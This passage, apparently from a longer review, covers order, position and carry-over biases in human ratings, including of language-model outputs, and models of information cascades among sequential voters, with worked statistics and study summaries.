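In a second experiment, 25 workers saw five small circles and then five large ones, while another 25 saw the large circles twice. The final five circles were the same for everyone, but their ratings averaged 8.99 in the first group and 6.78 in the second. Most of this gap was correct, because the question asked about a circle's place in the set, and perfect answers would have averaged 8.0 and 5.5. The clearer mistake was in the second group's first ratings of the large circles, which averaged 7.94, more than two points too high, because these workers did not yet know that the set contained no small circles.

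A further experiment tested whether workers noticed such mistakes. Fifty workers saw a small circle, then three large ones, and finally one slightly larger than the first. Half of them remembered afterwards that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given scores that contradicted this. Their scale had shifted between the two ratings.

Speech researchers call a related effect *range-equalizing bias*, the tendency to use the whole scale even when all the items are good. It matters for the *mean opinion score*, a standard measure of synthetic speech that averages listeners' ratings from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from a test of 187 systems, some of them recordings of real people. They then ran new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23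 and 11 systems, using different listeners each time.

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any sample from the top 11 systems. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many samples a 1. The worst of the 11 scored 1.28 points lower than in the original test, while the largest gain by any system was 0.15. Listeners still chose high ratings more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

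Among the top 11 systems, the number of pairs with a statistically significant difference also rose from 2 in the wide test to 25 in the narrower one. A mean opinion score is therefore hard to compare across tests. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the published score of Tacotron 2, a well-known synthesiser, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests differed in many ways, but one possible reason for the fall is that its competitors had improved. As with range-frequency judgment, shuffling the samples would not prevent this effect.

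The order of documents can also affect how people rate their relevance to a search. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) reviews a 1988 experiment in which Eisenberg and Barry asked people to rate 15 document descriptions on a seven-point scale. Raters avoided very high and very low scores early on, so they underrated the best documents when those came first. In 2004, Huang and Wang varied the number of documents from 5 to 75 and found no order effect with 5 or with 75. They guessed that people given 75 documents had become too tired to answer carefully.

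Sakai and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 259,000 labels for 160 search topics. Half the labels came from assessors who saw the documents in random order, and half from assessors who saw the likely relevant ones first. Agreement among assessors was almost the same in both groups. Assessors had only three levels of relevance and could go back and correct earlier labels, so they had less reason to be cautious with their early labels.

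Even so, seeing likely relevant documents first made assessors more inclined to approve documents that many search systems had ranked highly. High agreement cannot rule out an order effect, because the same order can shift everyone's judgments in the same way.

### People who judge AI outputs

Two experiments with 713 people more closely resemble current work with AI. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed participants blurred photographs with a box that an AI model had supposedly drawn around a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 images, with 60% of the boxes correct. Some people saw most of the errors in the first half, and others saw most of them in the second.

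Participants' accuracy was 0.76 in both groups. The order of the errors mattered slightly when the image was difficult and the model's box was wrong. People who saw many errors early ended up with boxes that overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% for people who saw most of the errors late. Early errors seem to have made people slightly less willing to rely on the model, although both groups rated its trustworthiness the same.

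In the second experiment, participants completed two sessions and believed the model had been updated between them. The model's accuracy in the first session did not affect how much they agreed with it in the second. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle for this kind of correction task. That conclusion seems reasonable for finding faces, where the right answer is fairly clear, but it may not hold for choosing between two long essays.

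There is more theory than data on how these effects change preferences between language models' answers. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stress or distressing material could shift what raters prefer, and that raters working under the same conditions could shift together. They offer a plan for testing this but no results. They also note that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually leave out how long a rater had been working, when she took breaks and what she had seen before, and that many do not reliably identify the rater. Without rater identities, researchers cannot match a judgment with the same person's previous one, so they cannot run even the simple lagged regression.

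Results from scoring tasks may also overstate order effects in pairwise comparisons. If a very bad item makes a rater score both answers in the next pair 4 points lower, she still prefers the same one. Her choice changes only if the previous item affects her scores for the two answers differently. For example, if an invented timetable in the previous item makes her check facts more closely, she would lower her score only for the answer that contains an error.

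### Where the shifts are larger

Careless or struggling raters usually show more carry-over. Mathur and colleagues analysed ratings of the emotions in news headlines as well as the translation scores. For the headlines, the carry-over coefficient was −0.04 among workers whose scores correlated poorly with the experts' and −0.01, not statistically significant, among the rest. Workers gave six other ratings between one judgment of an emotion and the next judgment of the same emotion, which may have weakened any carry-over. In the yes/no tasks, however, accurate workers alternated about as much as the others.

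Scores for early items are less reliable when raters are still learning the scale. Drift from fatigue grows with time, so a long batch can have unreliable scores at both the start and the end.

Ambiguous items are more prone to either effect. Baseball umpires reversed themselves mostly on borderline pitches, and order affected the face-finding task only on difficult images. Most disagreements about the Setswana tweets were between negative and neutral, a boundary that irony and indirect criticism often blur. These disagreements became more common in later batches. Long answers from language models often have strengths and weaknesses that a rater must weigh against each other, so they are probably ambiguous too.

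The sizes below use different units and comparisons, so they do not form a ranking.

| Study and task | Comparison | Size of the shift | Larger when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues, translation scores | Previous score one standard deviation higher | +0.030 standard deviations for good raters, +0.192 for rejected ones | Raters are careless, or good raters are early in a batch |
| Same translation scores | After a high-scored item, compared with a low-scored one | +0.18 standard deviations for one rater, +0.12 for the average of 15 | Raters share one order |
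| Same authors, yes/no tasks | Same label given to the previous item | From 50% to 46% (whether one sentence follows from another) or 36% (event ordering) | The task is event ordering |
| Same authors, emotions in headlines | Previous score for the same emotion | No significant effect among good raters | Raters agree poorly with experts |
| Beck and colleagues, tweets | Fiftieth item compared with the first | −2.8 points (hateful), −4.5 points (offensive) | No clear pattern across layouts |
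| Pei and colleagues, student work | 51st to 60th compared with the first ten | −0.21 standard deviations | The queue is longer |
| *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, student projects | Position within a session | No significant effect | Not applicable |
| Abdulmumin and colleagues, sentiment of tweets | Seventh batch compared with the first | Kappa falls from 0.92 to 0.60 | Labels are far apart in time, or tweets are near the negative/neutral boundary |
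| Wang and Pananjady, circle sizes | Same large circles after large ones, compared with after small ones | 6.78 instead of 8.99 out of 10, mostly correct given the question | The early items are unlike the rest of the set |
| Cooper and Yamagishi, synthetic speech | Only the best 11 systems, compared with all 187 | Up to −1.28 points on a five-point scale | A system is among the worst in its test |
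| Sakai and colleagues, search results | Likely relevant documents first, compared with random order | Almost no difference in agreement | Documents rank highly in many search systems (effect on approval) |
| Pesenti and colleagues, boxes around faces | Most model errors early, compared with late | Overlap with wrong boxes of 19% instead of 24% | Images are difficult |

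## Does it matter which of two answers is shown first?

An answer's position seems to have little effect on human raters. In one large dataset of model outputs, the second answer won about 53% of the decided comparisons, and part of that lead may exist because the second answers were better. Any position effect matters most when two answers are close in quality, because even a small effect can then change the vote.

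### A lean towards the second answer

In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. In the other 22%, the raters' combined preference was zero. With about 9,100 tasks, chance would almost never produce a gap of 5.1 percentage points.

Most of the gap comes from slight preferences, where the second response led 18.5% to 14.8%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves stronger preferences, where it led 23.1% to 21.7%. The second response therefore won 56% of the slight preferences but only 52% of the stronger ones.

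Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or raters may have favoured the answer they read last because it was fresher. Both could have contributed to the 5.1 points, so that figure is an upper limit on the effect of position, unless the better answers happened to be shown first.

The helpfulness scores fit the first explanation. Raters scored the second response higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, nearly the same gap. But they gave these scores while looking at both responses, just before choosing one, so a fresher impression of the second response could also have raised its score.

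The large share of slight preferences suggests that raters favoured the second answer because of its position, not because better models had filled that slot. If better models had filled it, clear wins should lean towards the second answer at least as much as narrow ones do. Raters had no tie option, so anyone who saw no difference still had to choose an answer, and a habit of picking the last one would show up mainly as slight preferences. A record of which model wrote each response would be a much better test.

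### How to read a swap test

A *swap test* separates the effect of position from the effect of quality. Raters judge the same pair of answers twice, once in each order. Their verdict is consistent if they pick the same answer both times, but if they pick the same slot both times, their preference has switched to the other answer.

Suppose that raters judge 100 pairs in both orders. They are consistent on 90 pairs, choose the second slot twice on 7, and choose the first slot twice on 3. Each consistent pair gives one vote to each slot, because the winning answer stands first in one order and second in the other. The second slot therefore gets 90 + 14 = 104 of the 200 votes, or 52%. In general,

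$$\text{second slot's share} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s - f}{2}$$

where s is the fraction of pairs in which the second slot won twice (0.07 here) and f is the fraction in which the first slot won twice (0.03).

If the ten inconsistent pairs had split 5 to 5, each slot would have won half the votes. Noise alone tends to produce an even split, since a rater who can't decide is as likely to switch one way as the other. The consistency rate only limits how far the votes could lean toward one slot. When 90% of pairs are consistent, the second slot's share could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, depending on how the other 10% split.

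A split of 7 to 3 is also weak evidence, because ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. With 1,000 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 70 to 30, which a fair coin would produce less than once in 10,000 tries. Swap tests need many pairs because the consistent ones, usually the large majority, don't show whether the rater favors the first or the second position.

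Low consistency does not prove a position effect. Raters as inconsistent as those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would reverse themselves on many pairs even if they ignored position. An even split between left and right can also hide position effects if some raters favor the left answer and others favor the right, so it helps to look at each rater's reversals separately.

### Swap tests with human raters

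*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Workers read two answers on a smartphone, chose A, B or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. The researchers placed each model equally often in positions A and B, and repeated about 1,970 pairs with the positions swapped. On average, over 90% of verdicts stayed the same.

Workers showed no particular preference for slot A or slot B across all the comparisons. This is stronger evidence than the consistency rate because each model appeared equally often in both slots, so better models in one slot cannot have hidden a preference for the other.

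The comparisons were fairly easy, though. Every model in a language was compared with every other on the same 20 questions, so GPT-4o, which usually came near the top, often faced much weaker models. The study also took the majority vote of three workers, which reduces the effect of one worker changing their mind. Workers could call a tie, and when both answers contained invented facts, they picked a winner in only 53% of comparisons. Some close pairs that would have been slight preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference were probably ties here, so position had fewer chances to affect the result.

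Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran a swap test without ties, giving each of 75 crowdworkers 15 pairs of answers to a single question, in both orders. Their benchmark, CoBBLEr, measures how often a rater picks the first answer both times and how often the second answer both times. For the human raters, the larger rate was 0.20, below the 0.24 or 0.25 that random choice gives.

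A rate below chance can still hide a preference for one slot. The random figure describes someone who tosses a coin for every vote. That person picks the first slot twice for a quarter of pairs and the second slot twice for another quarter, with no preference for either. The human rate of 0.20 is for one direction only. If the rate in the opposite direction was also 0.20, that would suggest noise. If it was near zero, one slot won close to 60% of the votes. GPT-4, as an AI judge in the same benchmark, scored 0.17 and 0.06, so the first slot won about 55% of its votes even though both rates were below chance.

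The 0.20 shows that the workers reversed themselves on between 20% and 40% of pairs, even though both versions of each pair came in the same set of 30 comparisons and they might have remembered their earlier choice. Their two rates would have to be reported separately to show whether they favored one position.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that people preferred response B in almost exactly half of 27,734 pairs. This is not evidence about whether display order affected their votes, because the researchers assigned the labels A and B at random after people had voted, when they merged the three existing datasets the pairs came from. Even if every voter had always chosen the left-hand answer, about half the winners would have been labelled B. The AI judges in the study did see the responses in the new A/B order,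 and they chose B in 52% to 61% of pairs.

| Study | How the answers got their places | Result for human raters | Possible share of votes for the favoured slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Stronger models may have come second more often | Second preferred in 41.6% of tasks, first in 36.5% | About 53% for the second, leaving out undecided tasks |
| Watts and colleagues | Each model equally often A and B | Over 90% of verdicts unchanged after a swap, no visible lean | At most 55%, from the swapped pairs alone |
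| Koo and colleagues | Every pair in both orders | Larger one-sided rate of 0.20 | 50% to 60% |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Random labels added after the votes | B preferred in almost exactly 50% | Unknown |

### Adding position to the Bradley-Terry model

In 1977 Davidson and Beaver proposed a version of the Bradley-Terry model that accounts for the order in which two items are presented. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions*, give the example of taste tests, where a judge may prefer a sample simply because it came first.

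Davidson and Beaver's model multiplies the odds of the first competitor by the same factor, γ, in every comparison. With strengths $b_i$ and $b_j$ as before, and η for the natural logarithm of γ,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid i \text{ comes first}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(b_i - b_j + \eta))}$$

If i is shown second, −η replaces η. η is positive when raters favour the first slot and negative when they favour the second. If the second slot wins 52% of votes between two equally strong models, η = ln(48/52), or about −0.08.

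Papers define this term differently, so their published values can't be compared without checking the definitions. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes α/2 where the formula above has η, so his α is the whole change in a chess player's log odds when she switches from black to white. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which describes software for fitting such models, reverses the sign, so a large positive value means that i is at a disadvantage.

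Fitting works as in the basic model, with η as one more unknown. At the best fit, the predicted number of wins for the first slot equals the actual number. The analyst must also fix the scale of the strengths, for example by making them sum to zero.

The votes must also contain enough variation in order to separate position from strength. Suppose model A always comes first against model B and wins 60% of the time. The log odds are 0.405, which tells us only that

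$$b_A - b_B + \eta = 0.405$$

A may be the better model, or the two may be equal and the first slot may be worth 0.405. No number of extra votes in the same order would settle it. Now suppose that A wins 60% when it comes first and 52% when it comes second. The second figure gives

$$b_A - b_B - \eta = 0.080$$

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives A a lead of 0.243. Subtracting them and halving gives η = 0.163. Without any position effect, A would win about 56% of the votes.

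We can estimate the order effect η without showing every pair in both orders. If A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A, the models' strengths cancel when we add the three log odds, leaving 3η. But we can't estimate η if, say, older models always come first and new models always come second. Adding the same amount to η and to every new model's strength would leave all the predictions unchanged, so we couldn't tell from the votes whether the new models were better or raters favored the second slot.

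The estimates can also diverge to infinity. In the basic model, this happens if one group of AI models won every comparison with the rest. The position term also diverges if the answer shown first won every vote. Either case is unlikely on a large leaderboard but quite possible in a small pilot study.

To measure an order effect, an analyst needs a record of which answer appeared where. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that shows programmers two suggested completions, one above the other, and logs which model was on top. For each vote, the ranking calculation codes the top model as +1 and the bottom model as −1, then predicts whether the top one won. The published formula has no position term and relies on random placement, but adding a constant to it would estimate the advantage of the top slot. *DIAL* (2026) similarly estimates AI judges'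 order effect separately from their agreement with people.

### Why close pairs show the largest effect

Even if η is the same for every pair, its effect on the win rate is not. With η = −0.08, the same small push has these results:

| A's win rate without a position effect | When A comes first | When A comes second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 4.0 points |
| 90% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 1.4 points |
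| 99% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 0.2 points |

A rater's slight preference for the right-hand side may be enough to decide her vote when both answers are good. It won't change her vote when one answer is good and the other is gibberish, because she has a strong reason to pick the good one.

An average over easy and close pairs can hide a large lean toward one slot among the close ones. Suppose 80% of pairs have an obvious winner and position affects only the other 20%. If the second slot wins 52% of all votes, it must win 60% of the votes on the close pairs. So the lack of an overall lean in the PARIKSHA data does not rule out a lean among its closest comparisons.

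The push itself may also be stronger in close pairs, if raters use position to break ties. A constant η would then be too simple. Glickman similarly lets white's advantage in chess vary with the two players' average strength, because stronger players may be better at exploiting the first move. In his 11,802 decisive games between players with similar ratings, white's advantage may have grown slightly at the highest ratings, but the trend was inconclusive. In the full set of 19,453 games, it was much clearer that stronger players drew more often.

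Without a tie option, raters who would have called these close cases ties must choose a side, and position probably sways their votes most easily. With a tie option, an analyst can count each tie as half a win for each side, which Butler and Whelan note can work well if the aim is only to estimate strengths. To predict ties as well, the analyst can add a parameter for how readily raters declare them. The standard version of this model makes a tie most likely when the competitors are equally strong, and it can also include position.

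### Reading order and waiting time

An answer's position is only a rough guide to when a rater reads it. In the CoBBLEr experiment, position matched reading order fairly well because the interface included instructions to open answer A and then answer B. When both answers are visible at once, a rater can start with either one or go back and forth between them.

The two positions can also differ in more than reading order. In Copilot Arena, users press Tab to accept the top completion and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. If they favoured the top one, it might be because they read it first or because it took one less key to accept. Random placement balances both influences between models, but a position term would measure only their combined effect.

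Some people may not read both answers. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *compar:IA*, which describes the French government's public arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models. Someone who stops after one satisfactory answer will favour the one she read first, while someone who reads both but remembers the second better will favour the second. A crowd that contains both kinds of reader could show almost no preference for either position on average. In Copilot Arena, the median vote came 7 seconds after the completions appeared, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that users considered both. Seven seconds may be enough to read a few lines of code, but not two long essays.

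Randomly placing answers on the left or right balances their positions, but it may not balance which answer people read first when one model is faster. If a website displays each answer as soon as it is ready, the faster model's answer will usually appear first, and many people will start reading it while the other side is still blank. Any advantage or disadvantage of being first then becomes a systematic error in that model's rating.

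Copilot Arena avoids this by holding back the faster completion until both are ready. Every pair therefore takes as long as its slower completion, and users were less likely to accept either one as the wait grew. Chi and colleagues then chose fast pairs more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. These results are about whether people vote at all, and don't show which completion they prefer.

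compar:IA also shows both answers together once they are ready. Termignon and colleagues still list speed as a possible bias, because generation time may affect users' attention, but they offer no measurement of it. If both answers appear at the same moment, a voter cannot tell which model caused the delay, so it is hard to see how the delay would favour one of them. It could still make her impatient and her vote less careful.

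### Does the beginning of an answer count for more?

Order might also matter within a single answer. Termignon and colleagues describe "prefix bias" as a common effect in which the early parts of an answer influence people's preferences too much. They cite *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025), but that study used the term for something else.

Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on existing human preferences, then added identity statements such as "I am a woman" to the start of answers. In one test, the two answers were identical apart from this opening, so an unbiased reward model would have preferred each version about half the time. A reward model trained on votes from a Reddit forum for legal advice preferred "I am a woman" to "I am a man" in about 90% of cases. Reward models built on other language models showed similar biases, so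 the researchers suspected that the preference data was the source.

The experiment shows that reward models' scores can depend strongly on what an opening phrase says. Because the phrase was always at the start, the experiment does not show that its early position adds to the effect. No human raters judged the altered answers.

People may still give more weight to the start of an answer, especially if they are tired and read only the first few lines. A direct test would use answers with one serious error, placed in the first paragraph for half the raters and in the last paragraph for the others. If the start counts for more, these answers should lose more often to the same competing answer when the error comes first.

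## Why can a sequence of sensible voters settle on the wrong answer?

When raters can see earlier votes, the group can go wrong even if no one has the biases, such as position and carry-over, that can affect a rater working alone. Each rater may have good reason to follow the first few votes, but a vote that only follows others adds no new evidence. In the standard model, if each rater would be right 70% of the time on her own, a long line of raters who see earlier votes settles on the correct answer only about 75% of the time, compared with about 92% for a majority of 11 independent raters.

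### How two votes can start a cascade

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something new. The model also fits raters who vote in turn on which of two outputs is correct.

Suppose answers A and B give different departure times for the same train, and exactly one is right, with each equally likely at the start. Each rater forms a private impression that is right with probability p > 1/2, and the raters' errors are independent. A rater sees the earlier votes but not the impressions behind them, and votes for whichever answer is more likely to be right. If the two are equally likely, she tosses a coin.

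The first rater votes for the answer she thinks is right, so her vote reveals her impression. If the second rater has the same impression, she votes the same way. If her impression is the opposite, the two cancel out and she tosses a coin.

Now suppose A is correct. Both votes go to A if both impressions are right, or if the first is right, the second is wrong and the coin lands on A. The same reasoning gives the chance of two wrong votes, and the rest is the chance of a split:

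$$P(\text{both correct}) = p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{2} = \frac{p(1+p)}{2}$$

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = (1-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{2} = \frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2}$$

$$P(\text{split}) = p(1-p)$$

With p = 0.7, these are 59.5%, 19.5% and 21%.

Suppose the third rater sees two votes for A, but her own impression favours B. Those votes are 0.595/0.195 = 3.05 times as likely if A is correct as if B is, while her impression favours B by only 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 to 1. The combined odds are 3.05/2.33 = 1.31 to 1 in favour of A, so A has a 57% chance of being right and she votes for it. If p is the chance that a rater's own impression is right (0.7 here), these odds are (1 + p)/(2 − p), which is above 1 whenever p is above 1/2.

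The third rater would have voted for A whichever output her own impression favoured, so the fourth rater learns nothing from her vote. The fourth rater therefore faces the same choice with the same evidence, and so does everyone after her. This is an information cascade, and nothing in the model can end it.

If the first two votes split, the third rater can tell that the first two impressions were opposite. She ignores both and votes for her own, as if she were first. Each new pair of votes is another chance for a cascade to start, so the eventual chance of a correct one is

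$$\frac{p(1+p)}{2}\left(1 + p(1-p) + [p(1-p)]^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{p(1+p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

For p = 0.7, about 75% of sequences (0.595/0.79) end in a correct cascade, and the other 25% end in a wrong one. Cascades usually start quickly, since the chance that none has started after ten votes is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%.

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this can happen even if raters see only the difference between the two vote counts, rather than the whole sequence. The net score beside a Reddit comment is such a difference, although everybody in the model votes, and most readers of a comment probably do not.

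### What each rater gains and the group loses

The third rater is right 70% of the time if she ignores the earlier votes and 74% of the time if she uses them, so it is sensible for her to follow them. But the thousandth rater is right only 75% of the time, because she is relying on the same two votes.

Independent votes keep adding information. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that observing earlier choices can break this result even if nobody lies and the voters have no common source. If each rater alone is right 70% of the time, a majority of three independent raters is right 78% of the time, which is better than a cascade of any length.

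Part of the loss comes from the coin toss, because it hides the second voter's impression. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) uses a different rule, under which an undecided voter follows her own impression. One answer's lead over the other then rises or falls by one with each vote, as a random walk, until either answer leads by two and a cascade begins. Under this rule, two matching votes always reflect two matching impressions, so the chance of a correct cascade is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

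| Each rater alone | Visible votes, coin toss when undecided | Visible votes, own impression when undecided | Majority of 11 independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 69% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The last column is probably optimistic for real raters. If an invented timetable looks convincing, it may fool most of them, and their errors will be correlated even though voting in private stops them from copying each other.

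Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached the same conclusion independently. In his opening example, 100 people choose between two restaurants. Before they get any private information, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Then 99 of them receive a signal that favours B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she goes by the slight initial advantage and chooses A. Everyone else also chooses A, although their combined information makes it practically certain that B is better.

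If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have known that the evidence so far was evenly split, chosen B, and started a correct herd. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the people behind her by ignoring her signal the "herd externality". It gives the group a reason to hide the first few choices. People who don't yet know their place in the queue may all prefer this, since most of them would benefit from the extra information.

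### Experts, strong evidence and late corrections

In the basic model, every impression is equally reliable. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that even tiny differences in reliability can matter if everyone knows about them. Suppose the first rater is right 71% of the time and all the others 70%. The second rater then defers to the first, and so does everyone else, so the group is right 71% of the time. If the first rater is right only 69% of the time, the second rater trusts her own impression, and her vote adds information. By the same steps as before, the group then has about an 80% chance of eventually settling into a correct cascade.

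A slightly less accurate first rater can make the group considerably more accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may help to have the least accurate people decide first and the experts last, because an expert who decides late can break a wrong cascade.

An ordinary rater may also have strong evidence. Suppose someone looks up the train and is 99% sure that B is right. The votes for A favour it by only 3.05 to 1, so she votes for B. Later raters can work out that she had a good reason, if they know such evidence exists.

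Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, let private evidence vary in strength and showed that a wrong herd can last forever only if there is a limit on how strong one rater's evidence can be. Without that limit, there is always some chance that the next rater has evidence strong enough to outweigh the votes so far, however lopsided they are. A long run of matching votes then becomes real evidence too, since nobody with strong evidence has objected.

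This result is about the very long run. A 1996 version of Smith and Sørensen's paper proves that when a correct herd is inevitable, the average time until it starts is infinite, unless some private evidence is conclusive. When only five or twenty people vote on each pair of outputs, strong evidence may arrive too late to help. Raters may also never be very sure in some tasks, such as comparing two summaries of a long document they haven't read.

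New public evidence can break a cascade much faster. Suppose a thousand people have voted for A, but almost all of them copied earlier votes, so the odds in favour of A are only 3.05. A website then reports that an automatic check, which is right 69% of the time, favours B. The check is less reliable than one rater's impression, but it cuts the odds to 1.37. The next rater's own impression is now strong enough to decide her vote, so her vote is informative again.

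Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such announcements help when each is as reliable as one private impression. With p = 0.75 and no announcements, the thousandth person had an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade. An average of one announcement per thousand people raised that chance to 86%, and an average of ten raised it to 98%. An announcement before anyone has voted is less certain to help. Early raters may rely on it and reveal less of what they think, which can leave some later raters worse off than with no announcement.

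### Do people really behave this way?

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of the urns. Participants then took turns announcing which urn they thought it came from, and earned money if they were right. When the early guesses gave later participants a rational reason to ignore their own draws, cascades usually formed.

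Participants in that experiment earned nothing for agreeing with each other, but rating projects sometimes do reward agreement, for example by dropping raters who often disagree with the majority. A rater in such a project may copy a vote she believes is wrong, because being in the minority would cost her money. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the basic experiment and added a version that rewarded conformity, and they saw substantial cascades in that version too.

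In other experiments, people followed the crowd less often than they should have. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments. To be right as often as possible, participants should have contradicted their own draw whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right. On average, they did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, they did it only 44% of the time.

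Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that part of this apparent stubbornness arose because Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the draws from the data instead of using the true figure, which the experimenters had told participants. Using the true figures for 30,683 decisions, mostly from the same experiments, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that participants followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have. The average participant went against her own draw once it had a 61% chance of being wrong, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. People still gave their own evidence too much weight, but this cost them fairly little money. When they should have followed others, they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned.

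The group benefits when raters give their own impressions even slightly too much weight. They then never need the coin to break a tie, so with p = 0.7 the chance of a correct cascade rises from 75% to 84%. A cascade can still begin, because a third rater who sees two votes against her own impression has a 70% chance of being wrong, and the average participant gave in at 61%. With p = 0.6, that chance is only 60%, so she would hold out. If everybody waited for a lead of three votes before following the others, the chance of a correct cascade would then rise from 69% to 77%. The third rater would be slightly less accurate, but the raters after her would gain.

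### Counting copies as evidence

A sensible rater who sees ten votes for A and none for B can work out that most of them may be copies of earlier votes, but this takes some effort, and she may instead treat them as ten separate opinions. Eyster and Rabin (2010) studied the effects of this mistake. They assume that each person knows earlier choices reflect private evidence but forgets that earlier people were also learning from each other.

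With p = 0.7, ten independent votes for A would favour it by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. A naive rater would therefore be 99.98% sure that A was right, when the true figure is about 75%. In the simple model she votes the same way as a sensible rater, but she is much harder to correct. The automatic check would barely affect her confidence. She would still vote for A even if she had looked up the train herself and that evidence alone would have made her 99% sure of B. An analyst who treats the ten votes as independent judgments will be far too confident in the result for the same reason.

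Banerjee points out that herding need not occur if each choice fully reveals the information behind it. If raters report exactly how likely they think A is to be right, each can combine the previous report with her own impression, and no evidence is lost. Sensible raters should therefore learn more from each other's scores on a scale from 0 to 100 than from votes. Naive raters, however, can go wrong with scores as well as votes.

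A naive rater counts the same evidence more than once. The second rater's score already includes the first rater's impression, so a third rater who treats the two scores as separate evidence counts that impression twice. The fourth counts it four times and the fifth eight times. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations of such a setting, naive people became completely confident in the wrong answer 11% of the time, while sensible people would always have reached the right one eventually.

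Sensible followers may waste much of the group's information, but on average they never do worse than they would by ignoring the votes, while naive followers can do worse. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people at a time chose after seeing earlier groups' choices. Participants would have done better if they had ignored everyone else.

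People may also pay more attention to how many others chose an option than to how those choices came about. In *Determining social mechanisms for sequential decision-making in a virtual pedestrian route choice* (2025), participants saw eleven other people choose between routes in a virtual evacuation and then chose one themselves. They mostly followed the overall majority and took little notice of the order of the choices. This is consistent with counting every choice as a separate opinion, but it could also be a reasonable shortcut, because the experiment gave them little way of knowing who had copied whom.

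### What is a wrong answer when tastes differ?

Many comparisons of model outputs have no factually correct answer, unlike a question about when a train leaves. If one output is terse and the other chatty, a developer may only want to know what share of people prefer each. The result is then wrong if it differs from what the same people would have said without seeing anyone else's votes.

In the cascade model, raters have no reason to copy each other on matters of taste. Someone who knows that she prefers terse answers learns nothing useful from forty strangers who prefer chatty ones. If she votes with them anyway, she must have another reason, such as wanting to fit in or save effort. Rational cascades are more likely when raters vote on something they can't easily check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program has a security flaw.

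Most comparisons involve both taste and fact, which makes other people's votes harder to interpret. Smith and Sørensen show that people with different tastes may form separate herds, or may end up in what they call *confounded learning*. Suppose raters compare two curry recipes, and it isn't clear from the text which will be hotter. Those who like hot food vote for the recipe they think is hotter, and the others vote against it. The two groups can balance each other so that recipe A would get, say, 55% of the votes whether or not it was hotter. Raters then can't learn from the votes which recipe is hotter, however many people vote.

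Raters keep using their own impressions, unlike in a cascade, so their votes remain split. The votes still provide some information about which recipe people choose, but they can't settle the factual question. A developer who sees the mix of votes might mistake it for evidence that herding isn't a problem and that the votes are informative about that question.

Independent votes are not always the best measure of quality either. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, argue that researchers often assume, without testing it, that an item's popularity in private votes equals its quality. They ran short online courses in programming and art, in which 25 people per condition voted for the best explanations written by other participants. Some voters could see earlier votes and others could not. New participants then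 tried to learn from the two explanations with the most votes.

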